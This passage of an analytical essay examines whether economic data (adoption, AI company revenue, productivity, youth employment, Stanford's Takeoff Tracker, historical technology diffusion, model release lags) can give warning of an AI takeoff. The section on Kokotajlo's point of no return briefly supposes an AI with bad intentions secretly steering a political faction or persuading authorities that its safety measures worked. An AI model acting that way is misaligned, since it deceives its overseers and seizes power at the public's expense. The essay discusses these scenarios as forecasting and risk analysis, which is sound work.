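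Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise describe adoption as growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that individuals' use has generally risen, but that some recent surveys of use at work show a reversal. It also cites a survey in which firms in America, Britain, Germany and Australia expected to adopt more of every kind of AI over the next three years except text generation with language models. Perhaps most of the firms that wanted text generation already had it.

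Adoption rates are a poor measure of capability because they come from yes-or-no questions. A firm that used a chatbot to polish emails in 2023 and has AI agents writing most of its software in 2026 counts as one user both times. The share of firms using AI also can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the models keep improving. It also depends on habit, legal caution and whether the IT department has approved a product. Usage surveys help track diffusion, but the adoption rates they measure would barely change in response to a takeoff.

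### Revenue

Revenue is a better measure of how intensively AI is used, because a firm with a thousand busy agents pays more than one with a few occasional chatbot users. Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest one to game. He added up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because Google does not report its revenue separately. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of about eightfold in early 2026.

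Much of this apparent acceleration could come from a change in the companies' shares of revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If those rates stayed at 3.5 and 10, combined revenue would grow 4.15-fold in a year that Anthropic started with a tenth of the total, and 6.75-fold in a year that it started with half, although neither company had sped up. Todd therefore wanted to see what happened once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold, AI revenue as a whole would have accelerated. If its growth fell to OpenAI's rate, the old trend would have continued.

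Anthropic's securities filings now give a partial answer. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026), more than twelve times what it was a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The run rate had risen by $10 billion during October, and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

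| Period | Growth in Anthropic's revenue | The same pace kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 (Todd's estimate) | about 3-fold | 81-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with the second | 45% | 4.4-fold |
| October 2026 (run rate) | 14% | about 4.9-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 12.3-fold | 12.3-fold |

Most of Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth happened before the summer. Revenue roughly doubled each quarter, on average, between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and then grew by 45%. By autumn Anthropic's growth rate was much closer to OpenAI's old rate than to its own earlier rate, which favours Todd's less dramatic interpretation. Anthropic warned in its November filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

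Slower revenue growth doesn't show that the models were improving more slowly. Todd had already doubted that revenue could keep growing at its early pace, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. A company that has sold all its computing capacity can add revenue only by raising prices or finding more chips, however good its next model is. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. The total is about 11 times its run-rate revenue.

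Prices make revenue harder to interpret in other ways. If a company cuts its price by 90% and customers respond by using 20 times as much, its revenue only doubles. Competition from open models also keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers' surplus from generative AI, the difference between what they would pay and what they do pay, was $172 billion a year by early 2026, and none of it counts as revenue. Subsidies would instead inflate revenue, because a company can increase sales by charging less than its costs. This probably explains little of Anthropic's growth, since its operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue.

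Todd also suggests watching the rent for AI chips. An hour on an H100 cost about $2 in spring 2026. The price had usually fallen by around 30% a year as more efficient chips arrived, but it had risen by 30% in the previous four months. Todd reasons that if AI could do an office employee's work, firms would bid up the price of running it towards an American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. One H100 can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, so rents could rise a lot. Rents could also rise because chips are scarce or expensive to make. For instance, Carollo and colleagues found that the data-centre boom had pushed up the price of memory chips. A rise in rents is better evidence of useful AI when the supply of chips is growing as fast as usual.

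### Productivity and jobs

Productivity, or output per hour of work, can diverge from revenue because firms may pay for tools that save little time overall. Software is a good place to look for a productivity gain because AI is good at programming and many programmers use it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

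At the top of that range, developers put more than twice as much coding activity into each release as before. Some of it may have improved the software, which a count of releases would miss, but the weak downloads suggest that users didn't find the software much more attractive. More likely, writing code was never the only constraint. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and persuade people to try it. AI research has similar steps, so a company whose models write several times as much code may not be making progress several times as fast.

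The information sector as a whole, which includes software and publishing, shows signs of a larger effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy overall. Both the timing and the sector are consistent with an AI effect, but timing alone can't separate it from the effects of other changes in the industry.

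Economists disagree about whether AI explains the recent rise in productivity across the American economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) in February that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that firms had finished investing in AI and were entering a "harvest phase". Past technologies also took years to raise productivity. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, concluded that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI.

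Brynjolfsson's estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs America added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fewer workers producing the same output means higher productivity. But the roughly 400,000 jobs removed from the count are only about a quarter of 1% of American employment, so the revision could have added at most about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Most of the increase must have other causes, and one good year isn't enough to identify them.

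Employment might reveal automation earlier, because payroll companies know each month whom firms are paying. The Stanford lab's Canaries Dashboard tracks 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in occupations exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed ones. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. The decline among young people is concentrated in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI, which is consistent with automation.

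The cause is still in dispute. The lab cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern, but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and firms that didn't. Lambert and Schindler instead attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Whatever the cause, workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so a large effect on them hardly changes total employment.

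### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Economic growth responds last, but the best-known definition of takeoff speed uses it. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would require world output to grow faster than it ever has, at about 19% a year compared with about 3% now.

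Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would still be enormously useful, so people would build it first and make money from it. If a company can raise the money to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a weaker system that could still transform the world, and collect six months of "absurd profits". On this view, the most powerful systems arrive in an economy that weaker ones have already changed, and anyone watching growth gets years of warning.

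### Why total output reacts late

Such a warning is hard to see at first because a fast-growing industry adds little to total growth while it is small. Suppose an industry makes up 0.5% of the economy and grows by 50% a year. It contributes 0.25 percentage points to total growth. If its growth rate doubles to 100% a year, it contributes 0.5 points, an increase of only about 0.25 points. The 2025 job revision could have changed productivity growth by as much. The table continues the example, with everything else growing by 2% a year.

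| Year | Total growth if the industry grows 50% a year | Total growth if it grows 100% a year | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.8% | 5.7 |

American economic growth often varies by a percentage point or more from year to year, so an economist would struggle to recognise the speed-up before the third year. The shares in the example are realistic, since Anthropic's run-rate revenue equals about 0.25% of American GDP, and some of that revenue comes from abroad.

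Falling prices also hide progress. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, such as housing, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much of everything. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the money buys just under twice as much. This further thousandfold improvement in the technology raises total output by only about 10%, because the things AI can't make have become the bottleneck.

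*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to Christiano's definition on the grounds that AI could improve smoothly for years and have no major effect on output until it was about to transform the economy. A reply, apparently by Christiano, considers a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI's output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes total output from 200% to 400% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI's output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so the economy has already doubled once and the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's definition.

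The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI's output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces half as much as people do. AI has added only about 50% to the economy in the four years before that, so takeoff counts as fast. AI revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing more than fourfold a year in the autumn. Such growth rates usually fall as an industry gets larger, and revenue is a poor measure of output. But if they lasted until AI rivalled human labour, the first unmistakable sign in world output would come too late for takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's definition.

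### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, thinks economic growth would give no warning. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he mainly expected ordinary growth of about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead".

The argument rests partly on regulation and habit. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time before anyone received it. An AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Governments could raise output a great deal by letting more people build houses or move between countries, but they forbid much of it, and Yudkowsky expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. On this view, world output stays near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules.

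Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect. In a nuclear pile, if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 1,001, it grows about 20,000-fold in 10,000 generations. An AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold. Chimpanzees share most of the brain design of humans but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

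The two disagreed more about output than about profits. Yudkowsky accepted that someone might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, but he thought this would neither double world output nor prevent the disaster he expected to follow. The large revenues of 2026 are therefore consistent with both views. They do count against a stronger claim, which Yudkowsky did not make, that AI would go from useless to overwhelming with nothing worth buying in between. Who is right depends on whether weaker systems can transform the whole economy, and for long enough, before a much stronger one appears.

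Christiano's definition also ties forecasts of takeoff speed to forecasts of its date. Anyone who expects world output to double during 2030 and takeoff to be slow must also expect output to double from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. World growth would already have to be near 19% a year, or soon reach it. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore evidence that very powerful AI is further away or that takeoff will be fast, but growth figures can't show which.

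### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, made a more general objection in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He starts from the premise that people who fear AI want to predict the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This may come well before any visible catastrophe.

Some set of AI abilities will speed up economic growth after a delay. Some set of abilities will bring about the point of no return, also after a delay. Kokotajlo sees no reason why the abilities or the delays should be the same, so either event could come years before the other. He gives several ways in which growth could come second:

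- Raising world output requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Secretly steering a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it cost $1 million a day to run.
- New products need factories, tests and customers, and established firms fight back. An AI with bad intentions might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked.
- Rival governments could keep their best systems for themselves, so that abilities which would have raised growth never reached the market.
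- Research tools could improve so quickly that by the time one generation had affected output, its successors had already become dangerous.

Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still close to its ancient trend and did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this parallel. It shows that a lasting shift of power can precede faster growth, but European conquest took centuries and used technology that did not improve itself.

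One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should speed up at least a little first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could probably also do something irreversible. His reply is plausible, but the 30% is a guess, and weaker AI could still raise growth by half a percentage point or so, which careful statisticians might detect. Kokotajlo agreed with another critic that the market value of AI companies would be a significantly better proxy than output, though financing and elections also affect market value, as they did in the autumn 2026 sell-off.

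Kokotajlo's scenarios don't make it certain that economic output will respond late, but later modelling of takeoff supports that order of events. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which accompanies Davidson's model, puts the chance of a takeoff in under three years at about 50%, partly because AI would probably automate AI research before the wider economy. That chance falls to about 30% if takeoff is measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research, rather than 20% of all cognitive tasks, because takeoff then begins earlier, when the economy as a whole has changed less.

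### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The most systematic attempt to find takeoff in economic data is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker, which began in June 2026 and is now called the Transformation Tracker. The original version, *Tracking the economic singularity*, builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who listed six signs that would suggest AI was about to cause explosive growth. The lab kept three: rising productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers, and a rising share of computing and software in the capital stock. It dropped the other three because they were hard to measure or could move in either direction, and added series such as output growth, real interest rates and energy use, bringing the total to 12.

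The lab first fits a straight trend to each series, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the data normally stray from it and for how long. It then simulates thousands of later histories in which the series keeps fluctuating as usual around its 2010 trend level, and compares the actual average over the past year with the simulated ones. An average above 95% of the simulated ones is "strong" evidence of transformation, one between 80% and 95% is "mild", one in the bottom 20% is "contradictory", and anything else is neutral.

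On 1 July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) classified six indicators as neutral, four as mild and two as strong, and found no decisive evidence.

| Reading | Indicators on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
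| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity (output not explained by labour or capital) and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its supply chain |

Only the interest rate signal changed from the May reading, going from neutral to mild. This adds little evidence, because people disagree about whether AI should raise or lower rates.

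By chance alone, about 20% of the 12 indicators, or two or three, should score mild or strong, and fewer than one should score strong. Six scored mild or strong, and two of those were strong. However, the simulations hold each series at its 2010 level, so a series that was already rising before 2010 can reach the strong category just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this design because it treats a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong indicators have been rising for a long time and might well have scored the same without the invention of chatbots. Several of the 12 indicators also overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

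Output and labour productivity are more informative here, and both were neutral. Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, had nevertheless called the 2025 productivity figure a turning point. Both judgements can be reasonable, because productivity growth of 2.7% is high compared with the previous decade but within the range seen from 1997 to 2019.

The tracker can rule out that a large economic transformation was already under way in America in mid-2026. If growth had jumped from 2.5% to the 19% of Christiano's slow takeoff, the one-year average would have passed 6% within three months. A rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would take a year to enter the average fully, and could still pass for normal variation. The tracker could also miss an early takeoff inside AI companies, because their sales are too small to move any of the neutral indicators much. In Yudkowsky's scenario, output and productivity would stay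 neutral until the day of the catastrophe.

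## What do past periods of deployment show?

Slow economic change in 2026 is hard to interpret. A technology may spread slowly because it does less than its promoters believed, so people try it and give it up, or because it works well but has to wait for lower prices, better products, new rules or staff who know how to use it. Sceptics point to driverless cars, which companies tested on public roads for years before anyone could hire one. People who expect takeoff point to electricity, which barely affected factories for 20 years and then transformed them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes their argument that, judging by precedent, even a transformative technology would raise productivity only after a long lag.

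A failed technology would also produce weak productivity gains, so adoption figures can't show whether a technology was overrated or just slow to spread. Two tests can help. The first is to look at the users who faced the fewest obstacles, such as a firm building a new factory from scratch. If even they gained little, people had overrated the technology. The second is to ask what changed just before use took off. If the technology itself had improved a lot, the earlier doubts were right at the time. If only the price, the interface or the organisation of work had changed, the technology was already capable enough.

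Some obstacles to deployment are evidence about AI's capability. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argues that regulation and entrenched interests could delay AI's use in the wider economy even while AI improved quickly. But if the main obstacle is inertia, AI is probably still inflexible, since a flexible system could fit into a firm's existing work much as a new employee does.

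### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation now known as the Solow paradox. Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* responded by comparing computers with electrification. The light bulb dates from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*. Manufacturing productivity did not begin to benefit much until around 1920, when the motors' share reached about half.

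Much of the delay came from the factory buildings. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove the whole production line through belts at a single speed, so owners stacked the floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the work on one floor in whatever order suited production. Few owners would tear down a profitable factory to do this, so many waited until they needed a new one.

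The electric motor is therefore mostly a case of delay. Motors could already drive machines well in 1900, and the later gains depended heavily on rearranging the factory. But power stations also became much more efficient over those 20 years, which made electricity cheaper, so a factory owner who decided in 1900 that electric power cost too much may well have been right.

Delay explains less about computers. American productivity growth eventually rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% between 1995 and 2004. But the computers that raised productivity in the late 1990s were much cheaper and more powerful than those Solow was writing about, and firms could connect them through the internet. Part of the apparent delay was therefore the time engineers took to improve computers.

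### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Other companies hurried to build their own, and in 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year programme to develop computers for this kind of AI. The market for the specialised machines that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and AI went through years of reduced funding, known as an "AI winter".

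A 1995 survey of early commercial expert systems by T. Grandon Gill found that firms were still using and maintaining only about a third of them. Most of the others had met their technical and economic goals, but firms dropped them because users never accepted them, the developers left or priorities changed. Expert systems also had technical limits. Programmers had to keep rewriting XCON's thousands of rules as DEC's products changed, and such systems failed on cases that their rules didn't cover.

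DEC had few obstacles and gained a lot, so the capability was real. It was also narrow, and people who expected the same method to reproduce expertise in general overrated it. Cheaper computers later removed one obstacle without bringing back the boom, although firms kept using similar rules in ordinary business software. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) offers another explanation for such cycles, using a model in which booms and busts result from how an innovation spreads through a network. If this happened in the 1980s, the bust was poor evidence about the technology.

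### Driverless cars

Google began its driverless car project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across America by the end of 2017, and Ford planned to have fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing services by 2021. All three forecasts failed. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

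Regulation explains little of the delay in Arizona, which had welcomed driverless testing since 2015. Waymo also had plenty of money, wide roads and mostly dry weather there, yet it took years to remove the safety drivers. The cars could handle ordinary traffic long before they could handle rare situations safely. The forecasters of the 2010s treated good demonstrations as evidence of reliability, so this part of the history supports the sceptics.

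By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's finding that across 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles equal only about 0.01% of the roughly three trillion that Americans drive each year. Low use was a fair guide to driverless cars' ability in 2016, but by 2026 it greatly understated what they could do.

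Some of the remaining limits concern capability. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure, the kind of rare situation that had held them back before.

### Language models before ChatGPT

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon gave selected programmers access to it. More than 300 applications were using it by March 2021, but most people had never heard of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later. Someone who measured AI progress by the number of users would have seen almost none for two and a half years and then an enormous leap.

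The model behind ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and programmers had been paying to use closely related models for months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was free and let people type questions in ordinary language. The interface and the price had changed much more than the model, so the last few months before the release are a clear case of product development lagging behind capability.

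It was reasonable in 2020 to doubt that GPT-3 was ready for the public, but by the summer of 2022 low use had become a bad reason to doubt OpenAI's models. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, while GPT-3.5 scored 70%. OpenAI had also used human feedback to train the newer models to follow instructions, so users no longer had to phrase a request as a passage for the model to continue.

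### The apparent stall of 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many observers saw little improvement for about two years. Willison (2024), writing in December, recommended an essay that asked whether AI progress was slowing, and summarised the new consensus that simply making models bigger had stopped working. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, compared the first stage of training to building a car and the later stages to souping it up. On this view, companies had stopped getting better models from the first stage and were tuning the ones they had, which raised benchmark scores without the large practical gains of earlier years.

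The journalist Kelsey Piper argued the opposite in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (2025). Progress, in her account, had become less visible to casual users because it now came in specialised fields that few people know well. A model that already writes a good email can become much better at graduate physics without most of its users noticing. Goedecke similarly argues that people easily notice when they are talking to someone less clever than themselves, but that this helps little in judging a model by conversation once it no longer makes obvious mistakes.

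*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* gives figures for this hidden progress. The top score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In a METR study from November 2024, AI agents beat human experts at machine-learning tasks when both had two hours. With more time, the median expert won, but the best agents still beat over a third of the experts at eight hours. OpenAI announced o3, the model with the 72% score, on 20 December 2024. The next day, readers could find headlines in four major American news outlets suggesting that AI progress was slowing.

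Public use gave almost no information about the new reasoning models. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Most people who thought AI had stalled were therefore judging it without having used the models that had improved the most.

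Piper's reading has held up better in mathematics and programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024, in the middle of the supposed stall, and by autumn 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems. A better interface could not have produced these gains. Piper wrote in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (December 2025) that AI wasn't "even slowing down".

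The sceptics had a stronger case about work that is hard to check. METR still found in November 2026 that models designed poor evaluations. The evidence that specialised gains had already reached the wider world was also weaker than it seemed, because *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* relied on a paper about AI-assisted materials science that MIT disowned in May 2025.

### A test of automation from 1999 to 2019

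Each of these cases concerns one technology, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked at American jobs as a whole to see whether an automation revolution had begun. They used O*NET, a government database of occupations that rates how automated each one is, from "not at all" to "completely". This gave them 1,505 reports on 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019.

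They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change the amount of automation, or at least which jobs have it. So they tested how well a job's other features predicted its level of automation, and whether the best predictors changed over the 20 years. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation between jobs, while the 25 most useful O*NET features explained about 55%. The strongest predictor was whether a machine sets the pace of the work, which is typical of old-fashioned mechanical automation.

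The same job features predicted automation throughout the period, and the average level of reported automation didn't change significantly. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. The main change was that jobs gradually acquired features that made them more suitable for automation, which should have raised the level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation.

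The sample was large enough to detect such a rise. If half the reports came from each decade and were independent, a change in the average of about a tenth of a standard deviation would have been distinguishable from chance. The weak point is the ratings, because as automation spreads, people may expect more of a job before they call it highly automated. Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson's own summary, accepts that such drift could have hidden a large increase. The drift could also explain why jobs became more suitable for automation without any rise in reported automation. But drift that affected all jobs equally would not have hidden a change in which jobs were automated, so the finding that the predictors stayed the same is the stronger result.

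O*NET is also slow to register change. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) explains that each annual release updates only about 100 occupations and carries over older ratings for the other 800. By 2019 most occupations had just two ratings. The study could detect a broad change that built up over a decade, but could hardly have detected a sudden one in 2018. A note added in May 2025 to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* says that five more years of data hardly changed the results, but for the same reason this is weak evidence about the period since ChatGPT.

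An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar conclusion after following employment since 1999 in occupations that writers had described as victims of automation. It found little sign that job losses were speeding up. Both studies are evidence against the claim that an automation revolution was already under way in the 2010s. They don't show what AI could do, because they measure only the automation that employers had adopted. Scholl and Hanson also suggest that workers have "little to fear" if a revolution does come. That goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from a period of gradual automation, when employment may have held up because workers had time to move to other tasks.

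### The argument that diffusion limits the speed of change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base a general theory of AI on the history of slow adoption. They divide the path from research to social impact into four stages: better methods, useful products, users who learn to work with them, and organisations and laws that adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and they argue that faster research does little to speed up the later ones. AI would therefore change the world gradually even if its capabilities improved very quickly. They expect the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

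Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI is overrated. Interest in their work rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users, but they thought that disappointment was a poor reason to agree with them, since their theory doesn't predict that capabilities will hit a wall. By the same logic, slow adoption isn't evidence against rapid progress inside AI companies.

They also distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it for something. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which is evidence of curiosity, but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers reached just 20% of people in three years, though a computer cost far more than a chatbot.

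AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Hospitals have been slow to install AI tools for detecting sepsis, yet one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys must differ in whom they asked or what they counted as use, and each side has chosen the one that supports its argument.

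More importantly, takeoff doesn't require hospitals to adopt anything. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they don't have to persuade a customer. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that a quarter of OpenAI's employees have at least four AI agents running at once every week, and that its legal and personnel staff have adopted agents almost as fast as its programmers. Companies that don't make AI will probably be slower, but adoption by AI companies matters most for takeoff.

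In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Ajeya Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost exclusively for AI research, sell just enough to keep investors interested, and turn to the wider economy only once they had a far more capable system. The outside world would see very little change, then a great deal at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. For example, driverless cars needed two decades of gradually expanding trials, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

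AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long trials reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. How far companies can get without deployment depends on whether that inefficiency lasts. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models became very good at mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers without customers, but they improved less at the kind of messy work Narayanan had in mind.

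*AI hasn't seen widespread adoption* goes further than Cotra and argues that companies have deliberately neglected profitable workplace products in order to automate research. This fits poorly with how hard they now compete for business customers and how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* argues that AI would spread through the economy first, because research needs long-term planning and good judgement, and AI that can do it could already do many other remote jobs. But adoption can lag behind ability. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account it could take decades, and an AI company could finish automating its research in the meantime.

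Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some of this. They doubt that self-improving AI would overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, but they acknowledge that their theory is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve self-improvement. Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his views substantially if he saw AI systems leading teams and handling significant sums of money inside AI companies. The two also wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their theory is therefore strongest on jobs and productivity, and gives much weaker grounds for expecting warning of a takeoff or an AI-assisted attack.

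### The limits of historical comparison

Five cases are too few to yield a reliable rate, and people chose them knowing how they ended. Electricity is the standard example of delayed success, while most technologies that spread slowly and then disappeared have been forgotten. Suppose 90% of technologies that eventually transform the economy have little effect in their first five years, as do 95% of those that never transform it. Someone who initially put the chance of a transformation at 50% should lower it only to about 49% after five slow years.

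The comparisons also depend on the starting date. David matched 1990 with 1900 by counting about 20 years from the first memory chips and microprocessors, and about 20 from the light bulb and the power station. If David had counted from the first commercial computers in 1951, the computer age would have been almost 40 years old in 1990, and electricity was already raising productivity at that age. The possible starting dates for AI are even further apart. Forty years from the field's founding in 1956 was 1996, and 40 years from ChatGPT's release will be 2062.

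None of the earlier technologies did research on itself. Computers came closest, because engineers have long used them to design better chips. Chips designed this way improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, but people still chose the designs, and new generations needed expensive factories. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET's *When AI Builds AI* project considered whether AI in AI research was just another such tool or the start of full automation, and observers disagreed.

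Forecasts of its effect therefore rest mostly on judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

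## How far ahead of the public are companies' unreleased systems?

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the first to do so will probably be models that only their makers can use. Outsiders get each new capability after a release lag, the time between a company having it internally and the public having access to it. They usually learn how long a lag was only after it ends.

### Known release lags

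| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 (press reports of "Q*") | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 (OpenAI's announcement) | Months away in August 2025 | At least several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | Selected partners in April, a public successor by mid-June | 6 weeks for partners, probably under 4 months for the public |
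| Research version of Claude | 10 August 2026 (Anthropic's announcement) | None by late November | Over 3 months, if Anthropic was still using the same version |

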